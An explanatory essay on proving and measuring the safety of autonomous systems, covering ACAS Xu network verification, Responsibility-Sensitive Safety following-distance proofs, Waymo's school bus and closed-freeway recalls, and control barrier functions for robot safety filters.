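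None of these figures is a real-world accident rate, because sampling evenly across the range treats a 78 mph drone pursued by a jet near the speed of sound as being as likely as an everyday encounter. The figures also depend heavily on how the intruder behaves. For the same range, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports about 8 collisions per million sampled encounters when the intruder flew straight, but 410 to 600 per million when it turned steadily. If a faster intruder chases the drone, no advisory can guarantee an escape, so any safety proof has to assume some limit on what the intruder does.

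Sampling does better where failures are common. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a verifier for controllers that steer by camera images. Uniform sampling found most of the failing runs and used the least computation of any step in the verifier. It makes sense to sample first and run the more computationally intensive analysis only on cases where sampling finds no failure.

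### What Bak and Tran proved

After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran tried narrower operating conditions. They proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Just below that speed range, at 964 ft/s, they found a collision with the original networks.

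The proved range starts at about 680 mph, faster than airliners cruise, so it excludes most drones. The proof also relies on all the favourable assumptions about sensors, obedience and the intruder. The analysis checks the distance only once a second, so it doesn't strictly rule out a near collision between checks. In that time, aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone. Bak and Tran describe a known way to close this gap by enlarging the regions slightly.

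The theorem's most important limit is that it applies only to the rounded system. Relying on it to fly the original networks would repeat the mistake of Backpropagation Clipping, whose code departed from the proven design. Developers could easily fix this by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, perhaps with little loss of performance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites evidence that even coarse rounding of a controller's inputs often reduces performance only slightly. It also presents a method that uses failed closed-loop proofs to work out how to repair the controller.

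Rounding also makes the analysis much faster. Bak and Tran verified a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute for the two fixed speeds in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, while the earlier analysis of simpler networks had taken 227 processor-hours. However, the older method can account for sensor error and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's analysis did not. Rounding is practical only for controllers with few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of cells.

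### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak thought that verifying the original networks over their full range was beyond the available tools. Recent results on a related system suggest that progress has been slow. An annual competition for closed-loop verifiers includes VerticalCAS, a simplified system of nine small networks that issue climb and descent advisories. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. In the test, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards it, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds.

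If the pilot responds to advisories with moderate acceleration, the tools prove the system safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. With the worst response that the rules allow, they prove only the slowest descent safe. The tools agree on every case that more than one attempted, and each answer takes less than a second. One tool found all its violations by random simulation. Violations occur when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so they are not yet near collisions. Across all 12 problems in the competition, Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same successes and failures as in 2025, and the main improvement was in speed.

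These proofs cover a few seconds of flight from a narrow set of starting states. Longer periods are difficult to verify because forward analysis adds a little error at each step, and the errors accumulate. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) had to split its safety goal into two weaker ones because one established tool could not handle unlimited time and another could not handle the equations of motion.

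One way around the time limit is to return to properties of single outputs. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, which its developers demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. Engineers first prove that a system stays safe for ever if its controller always picks from a certain set of actions in each state. They then check that the network never picks anything else. This is an invariant argument, like the one for the robot arm's speed limit. A property of single outputs can therefore guarantee separation if engineers derive it from a proof about the closed loop. The ten properties of 2017 came instead from expectations about sensible advisories. Researchers still use the 45 networks to test tools on such properties, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

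Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, instead reproduce the table exactly. They run each trained network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks this list before it uses the network. For simplified horizontal and vertical systems, the networks alone are right on at least 97% of points, and the network and list together match the table on all of them. This combination is almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one. That is small enough for current aircraft computers, though the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these.

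The approach eliminates compression errors at the grid points, but real sensor readings fall between those points. The guarantee also still covers only single outputs. If the table would steer a drone into an intruder's path, the compressed version will do the same.

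## A proved safe following distance for self-driving cars

The safety proof from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, covered the closed loop from the start, unlike the first ACAS Xu proofs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked backward from a collision to determine what a car must do at each moment to rule it out. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

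### Never the cause of a crash

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

A car that obeys all five RSS rules can still be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car in the middle lane can't escape if the vehicles around it all close in, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay off the road. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash. This follows the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they might do. If all road users followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

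RSS defines "cause" by setting limits on what other drivers can reasonably do. Anyone who exceeds those limits is responsible for what follows. If the limit on braking is 8 metres per second squared (m/s²) and the car in front brakes at 10, a rear-end crash counts as the front driver's fault. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this also helps manufacturers, whose liability is now unpredictable because nobody has settled where their responsibility ends.

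### The distance formula and its proof

The first rule has the simplest formula. A car following another in the same lane needs a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the reaction time of the rear car.
- a is the most the rear car can accelerate during that time.
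- b_min is the braking that the rear car can always count on.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car could do.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, assuming the worst case, in which it is speeding up. The third is the distance it then needs to brake to a stop. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

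Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph). The rear car takes 1 second to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 31 metres before it starts braking and another 128 metres while slowing from 32 m/s to a stop. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

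The first of the proof's two steps shows that the formula only has to compare where the cars stop. RSS assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the front one slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it positive at both.

The second step extends this to a whole journey. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the safe distance, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. If the gap is safe at some moment, a crash can't happen before the situation becomes dangerous. At the instant it does,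 the gap is exactly the safe distance, which is enough for the proper response to prevent a crash. That response ends with the car either at a safe distance or at a standstill, and the same argument applies from there. This is an invariant argument about the closed loop, like the one for the robot arm's speed limit.

In traffic, the car can apply the rule to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

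*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system in which a complex controller drives until the RSS condition fails, and a switch then hands over to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The proof has to cover only the switch and the simple controller, not the neural networks that do the everyday driving. However, each kind of situation, such as a junction or a cut-in, needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo warns that the number of situations is huge, and where no rule exists, the car relies on the complex controller alone, with no proof of safety.

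### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

The formula can give an unsafe distance if the numbers put into it are wrong. If the rear car in the example can count on braking at only 2 m/s² instead of 4, it needs about 231 metres. If it keeps to 103 metres and the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits the stationary car at nearly 23 m/s (51 mph).

| Both cars at 30 m/s | Safe distance |
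|---|---|
| Original example | 103 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 70 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 114 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 159 m |
| Rear car can count on only 2 m/s² | 231 m |

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines where these numbers come from. The paper came out of a joint project with Intel, which was promoting RSS. How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres and the road surface, and some tyres grip well enough to brake harder than the usual limit of 1 g (9.8 m/s²). A proof that relies on a limit to the front car's braking therefore also relies on an assumption about how well a stranger's tyres grip. The rear car's brakes may also be worn, wet or overheated.

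Slopes and curves also change the safe distance. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², and the safe distance in the example grows from 103 metres to about 137. In a curve, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. If a wet road allows 5 m/s² and the curve needs 3, then √(5² − 3²) = 4 m/s² remains for braking, because the two forces act at right angles.

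The hardest case is when conditions change during braking. The average grip over a kilometre of road matters much less than the grip under each tyre during the stop. The front car may brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. The danger comes from the difference in grip, because a gap of 62 metres would be enough if ice limited both cars to 2 m/s².

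Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², approaches a badly maintained lorry travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at only 2 m/s². With the same reaction time and acceleration as before, the car would stop short of the lorry's stopping point, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car is much faster at first and would hit the lorry long before either stopped. The safe distance is actually about 28 metres. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. If an engineer used the formula without that condition, the proof would not apply to the car. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case.

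Developers could make the proof hold almost everywhere by choosing very pessimistic numbers, but the car would then keep impractically long gaps. The common two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres at 30 m/s. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second. The distance was about 40 metres on good roads, but about 695 metres with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface. Other drivers would not tolerate a gap that long on a summer day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised the trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values.

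Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as icy hills or a dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, with a separate proof for each. The car then has to recognise which region it is in. For example, it could switch to the icy region when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, before any sensor detects ice. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether the car has identified the right region, which developers can study separately. The car can still get this wrong, and if it mistakes ice for dry road, it will follow at 40 metres, a distance proved safe for dry road.

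Reaction time is easier to control, and each tenth of a second saved in the example shortens the required gap by nearly five metres. But reaction time can also easily increase. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers cars that send some of their computing to a remote server over a wireless link, which adds a variable delay. The researchers' system checks the gap against the safe distance for the longer reaction time. If the gap is too short for remote computing but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer, the system prepares to switch. They tested it in simulation and on a real car.

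### A machine-checked proof and an alarm

The original proof was on paper. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They proved that two cars in the same lane never collide if the rear one follows RSS, and did the same for cars driving towards each other. The invariant is that the rear car, braking as gently as RSS allows, would stop behind the front car even if the front car braked as hard as possible.

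They also proved that this is the shortest safe distance. If the cars start even slightly closer, they can collide while behaving within the assumed limits. Shortening the gap therefore requires better brakes, faster reactions or stronger assumptions about other drivers, not a cleverer proof.

Strauss and Mitsch then translated the model into Python and proved that the translation preserves safety. Their proof treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, the same simplification that Mironov exploited in privacy software, though they point to a known method for dealing with it. The model leaves out tyre friction and sideways movement. It also still assumes that the rear car has the weaker guaranteed braking, so it doesn't cover the lorry example.

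A machine-checked proof can't show that a real road matches the model. To check this, Strauss and Mitsch use monitors, which a tool called ModelPlex derives automatically from the model. A monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. Roughly, it accepts the change if the gap is safe and both cars are accelerating and braking within their limits, or if the gap is unsafe and the rear car is stationary or braking at b_min or more. The safety proof applies to the car's actual behavior as long as the monitor accepts each step. If a step falls outside the proof's assumptions, the monitor raises an alarm.

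In one simulation, the rear car had a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The alarm went off when the car broke the rule, early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash that followed.

How much an alarm helps depends on which assumption has failed. In the 103-metre example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car brakes at only its guaranteed 4 m/s², it will hit the front car at about 9.5 m/s. But if the road is dry and the rear car can really brake at 8, an alarm gives it time to brake harder and stop with room to spare. If the failed assumption is the rear car's own grip, the monitor can detect the problem only once the car is braking and not slowing enough, and by then the car can't brake any harder. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could test their brakes lightly now and then to find out earlier. Monitors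 also depend on the sensors, so they can't raise an alarm about a vehicle that the sensors missed.

### Counting only avoidable crashes

A simulated attacker can always make a self-driving car crash by ramming it, but testers learn nothing about the car from such a crash. To find real faults, they need to exclude crashes that no driver could have prevented, and RSS can help them do that.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system called CARS to do this. At every step of a simulation, CARS picks the nearby vehicle best placed to endanger the tested car and controls it with a model trained on recorded traffic. The team trained this model further by rewarding it for closing in on the tested car and hitting it. After each crash, CARS replays the scene with that vehicle's movements unchanged and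 a reference driver in place of the tested software. The reference driver keeps to the same path and can only brake. If it avoids the crash, the tested software should have avoided it too.

The main reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with a driver that brakes according to RSS. On city traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore, CARS produced 408 crashes. The table gives the share of crashes that each reference driver would have avoided, for CARS and three other scenario generators.

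| Scenario generator | UN driver | Japanese driver | RSS driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

More than half of the crashes from each of the older generators were unavoidable even for the reference drivers, so a simple crash count would have been misleading. SafeSim's figure is based on only 29 crashes, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 64%, is far below the result for CARS. At a German roundabout, where vehicles approach from the side and braking alone is less useful, the UN driver would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes that CARS produced.

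The share of the same 408 crashes that counts as the software's fault ranges from 79.7% to 97.1%, depending on the reference driver. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. As with any adversarial test, these figures are not crash rates.

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt RSS to estimate whether a crash is physically avoidable. RSS distances are deliberately cautious, so a good driver could still get out of many situations that RSS classifies as dangerous. The researchers removed the reaction time from the formulas, assumed the hardest possible braking and allowed for steering. They then trained an attacker to cause crashes in situations where the estimate indicated that a crash could be avoided. Three simulated drivers crashed in 89% of runs on average, compared with 83% under the best earlier method.

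Those drivers were weak because they received only four numbers about their surroundings. In a separate test on left turns across traffic, a more capable system that drives from raw sensor data crashed in 16% of runs. Training on the scenarios also cut one weak driver's crash rate from 85% to 7% of test runs on routes it had not seen.

Neither team attacked a car following RSS. The closest test was the replay, in which the RSS driver avoided about 396 of the 408 crashes, but the attacker couldn't react to the new driver. A red team that adapted to an RSS car might cause more crashes. The 12 or so remaining crashes would contradict the proof only if the attacker had stayed within the limits RSS places on other drivers, and an attacker that cuts in at the last moment breaks those limits.

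### RSS in products and standards

RSS attracted industry support early. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, an undated brochure whose latest news is from 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had adopted RSS for its Apollo driving platform, and a Chinese standards body had approved a proposal to base a safety standard on it. These announcements don't show how many cars run RSS in 2026. Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as the basis of Mobileye's own self-driving car.

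RSS has influenced the questions that standards address more than the answers they adopt. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard about safety models' assumptions about other road users. UN Regulation 157 instead compares automated cars with a careful and competent human driver. Researchers still use RSS widely, as a benchmark in the two scenario studies and as a working safety check in Dehler and colleagues' test car.

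### Statistics as a last resort

In its brochure, Mobileye calls statistical argument "a last resort" for developers who can't formally verify their design. The company argues that because RSS is proved, testing is needed only to check that the car implements it correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a fair objection to judging safety by counting miles. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimate is a thousand times safer than human drivers. Testing for this would take 30 billion miles by their estimate, and changing one line of the planning software could mean starting again. They argue that simulation doesn't solve the problem because a simulator that is accurate for one driving style may not predict how people react to another.

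But no proof can supply the values of b_min and b_max. Koopman and colleagues argue that any particular limit on braking is likely to hold most of the time but not always, and that calling it the "worst case" only hides the problem. Mobileye's proposal also depends on statistics for the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensors to one dangerous error per billion hours, by using separate systems that each detect every object. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without an error support a rate of at most 3 in 100,000 per hour for each system, so two independent systems would fail together about once in a billion hours. If heavy rain or low sun can blind both at once, the systems are not independent and the joint failure rate could be far higher.

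Developers using RSS therefore still need statistics, but they can measure events other than deaths. They can record how often the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s², how often the road has too little grip to brake at 4 m/s², and how often a sensor misses a vehicle. These events should be much more common than fatal crashes, so a test fleet can estimate their rates far sooner. Most of them will do no harm, because nobody happens to be making an emergency stop at the time, so their combined rate is a cautious upper bound on the rate of crashes that the proof covers.

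That bound includes only the assumptions someone has written down. Anyone using the formula without its condition on braking would have left the lorry example off the list. Crash records, such as Waymo's from millions of driverless miles, also include failures that nobody thought of.

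## Waymo's crash statistics and the school bus failures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, supports its claim to be safe with a statistical estimate rather than a proof, comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its cars have repeatedly broken the rules at stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes, both uncommon situations. Hardly any of these failures caused a collision, so they barely affect the crash statistics.

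### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers (2026) repeats in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. Even at that pace, they would have passed 200 million by autumn 2026, and the fleet has grown since.

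A comparison of this kind divides the fleet's crashes by the number human drivers would have had over the same miles. Nobody can observe that second number, so analysts build a benchmark from records of human crashes. The benchmark has to cover similar roads, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and it has to count the same kinds of crash. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, while a driverless car's sensors record them, so comparing all crashes would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported.

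Even if the true human crash rate were half the benchmark, a measured 95% reduction would still be a 90% reduction. A small number of crashes causes more uncertainty than a benchmark error of that size. If a fleet has one serious crash where the benchmark predicts 20, the reduction is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 99.9%. With five crashes where the benchmark predicts 100, the reduction is the same, but the interval narrows to between 88% and 98%. Deaths are rarer than serious crashes, so comparing death rates takes far more miles.

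None of this makes the 95% figure implausible, but it is an average over all the fleet's driving, most of which is nowhere near a school bus.

### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of only one incident, but reasoned that there had very likely been others because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week.

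Waymo explained the cause of the school bus failures in a December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

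Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. The company installed a software fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect and did not require any car to go to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

By then the company and the schools disagreed about whether the fix had worked. Waymo believed that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The Austin school district wrote in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Cameras on the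 district's buses had recorded 23 illegal passes by January 2026, and the district told Education Week (2026) that the passes had continued after the recall.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person who helps cars in unclear situations, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The November update, which corrected how the software ranked two goals, could not prevent a mistake by a person.

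Five human drivers also passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. That was reasonable, because a failure rate is more meaningful when compared with the human rate. But the comparison requires the number of school buses each group encountered, which a count of violations doesn't include.

### The recall query of November 2026

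On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency reviews whether an earlier remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that "a majority" of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential. The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

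Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. NHTSA compared the roughly eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the update with the almost one year between then and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the first eight weeks and 20 in the next 30 weeks of school, two thirds of them would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. The real counts may be very different, and until they are public, no one can tell whether the fix failed, helped a little or left only failures with other causes.

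Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because not every violation leads to a citation. In the first event in the company's recall filing, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The absence of citations is encouraging, but the number of violations per bus encountered would be much better evidence, and Waymo is well placed to produce it.

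### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones followed much the same pattern. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, and some had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, so that, as with the school buses, the software ranked a reasonable goal above a more important one.

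Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June. According to Rivers, eight more incidents in closed lanes happened between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

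The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that this had happened again despite the corrective actions taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other cities too.

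On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the causes as Waymo described them:

- In unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries.
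- A car may respond wrongly when police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. This recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

The DMV acted on how the cars drove, without waiting for an injury. A regulator that looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act on the closed-lane incidents, because a car that drives through a construction zone without a collision just adds crash-free miles to the record.

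### A safe fleet that fails in one situation

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but much worse in one situation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles and meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, or 10,000 times. It illegally passes the bus 10% of the time, compared with 1% for human drivers. One in a thousand of the fleet's illegal passes ends in a serious crash.

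| Over 200 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes of all kinds | 200 | 10 |
| Stopped school buses encountered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal passes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious crashes during illegal passes by the fleet | – | 1 |

Waymo's fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers but is ten times as likely to pass a school bus illegally. Both figures are correct, and they are compatible because a car can pass a school bus illegally without crashing.

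Suppose the developers fix the school bus problem completely. The expected number of serious crashes falls from ten to nine, and the reduction compared with human drivers rises from 95% to 95.5%. Chance alone would move the number of crashes by about three in either direction, so nobody could tell from the crash rate whether the fix had worked. Collecting the data would also take almost two years at two million miles a week.

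Counting encounters with stopped school buses shows much sooner whether the fix worked. The same fleet meets 100 stopped buses a week and passes ten of them illegally. If the fix did nothing, the chance of a week without an illegal pass would be about one in 40,000.

The overall crash rate is still the better guide to whether the cars should be on the road at all, because removing them would put some of their passengers back into cars with human drivers. Waymo could fairly make this argument against a general suspension. The argument is weaker against the request from school districts in Austin and Atlanta, which asked only that the company stop offering rides during school pickup and drop-off hours.

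### What an update does to earlier miles

By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles, all of them before the release that caused the school bus defect. At the invented encounter rate, they would have met 5,000 stopped buses over that distance. If they had handled every one correctly, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 0.06%. That estimate would have been sound for the old software but badly wrong a few weeks later, even though the release changed only the predictions fed into the feature that made the cars drive on.

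Mileage from before an update is evidence that the new version is safe only to the extent that the update did no harm. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault somewhere, driving more miles before the next update cannot lower that chance. A company that updated its software every two weeks would have about a 23% chance of introducing at least one such fault in a year.

Restarting the mileage count after every update would make statistical evidence nearly impossible to gather. A fleet that kept one version for eleven weeks, at two million miles a week, would collect 22 million miles, less than a tenth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need for evidence about deaths. Restarting would also be too strict, because most of the code usually stays the same and many updates remove faults. Developers can also run new software on recordings of past drives.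 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to simulation because people react to how a car drives, but this matters less with a school bus that stays where it is until the children are clear. Recorded encounters should therefore be a good way to find out whether an update makes the car leave too early.

Updates can also extend the service to roads that the earlier miles don't represent well. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Los Angeles only in November 2025, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The first 100 million miles could therefore provide little evidence of how a public freeway service would handle construction zones.

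### Testing the fix directly

In its 2025 recall filing, Waymo mentions a "successful validation" of the school bus fix but doesn't say how many encounters it tested or how they varied. A convincing test would measure the share of encounters in which the car passes the bus illegally, whether or not it hits anything.

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. If the old software failed in 10% of encounters, 29 clean trials would show at 95% confidence that the new software does better. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. The old software should go through the same test. If it passes too, the test doesn't reproduce the defect, and a clean result for the new version is little evidence that the defect is fixed.

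The trials also have to resemble the failures on the road. In the recalled defect, cars slowed or stopped correctly and then drove on, so each trial has to continue until the bus withdraws its stop arm. The Atlanta car came from a side street, and the Austin car came from the opposite direction while other drivers around it passed the bus. The trials must include remote assistants, preferably without telling them which calls are staged. The scenes must also vary, because repeating one scene 300 times on the same empty street would not produce 300 independent trials.

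Testers can first red-team the car by looking for arrangements of buses, traffic and children that make it fail. To estimate a failure rate, they then need a separate set of trials, chosen in advance to match the encounters the fleet has on the road. After release, cameras on school buses could provide an independent count of violations, and Waymo's logs could provide the number of buses its cars met. Testers would need to repeat at least the recorded part of the test after each update that affects prediction or the ranking of goals.

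California has set a condition of this kind for Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. More crash-free miles on city streets would not meet this condition.

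## Safety filters on humanoid robots under attack

Some of Waymo's failures happened because the software ranked its goals wrongly. Robot engineers often guard against this by putting a safety filter between the motors and the software that pursues goals. The filter checks every command, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe one.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

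A neural network can replace the pilot. As with the self-driving system that switches to a simple controller, the proof does not cover the network, so engineers can change the network without repeating the proof.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, whose theory Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is at least zero in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. The filter then allows only commands for which

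dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x),

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command and a is a positive constant.

Suppose a wheeled robot has to stay at least half a metre from a wall, and h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5 metres. If it approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ a·h. With a = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when h is 2 metres, at up to 0.5 m/s when h is half a metre, and not at all when h is zero. When h is half a metre, the filter leaves a 0.3 m/s command from the planning software unchanged but reduces a 1 m/s command to 0.5 m/s.

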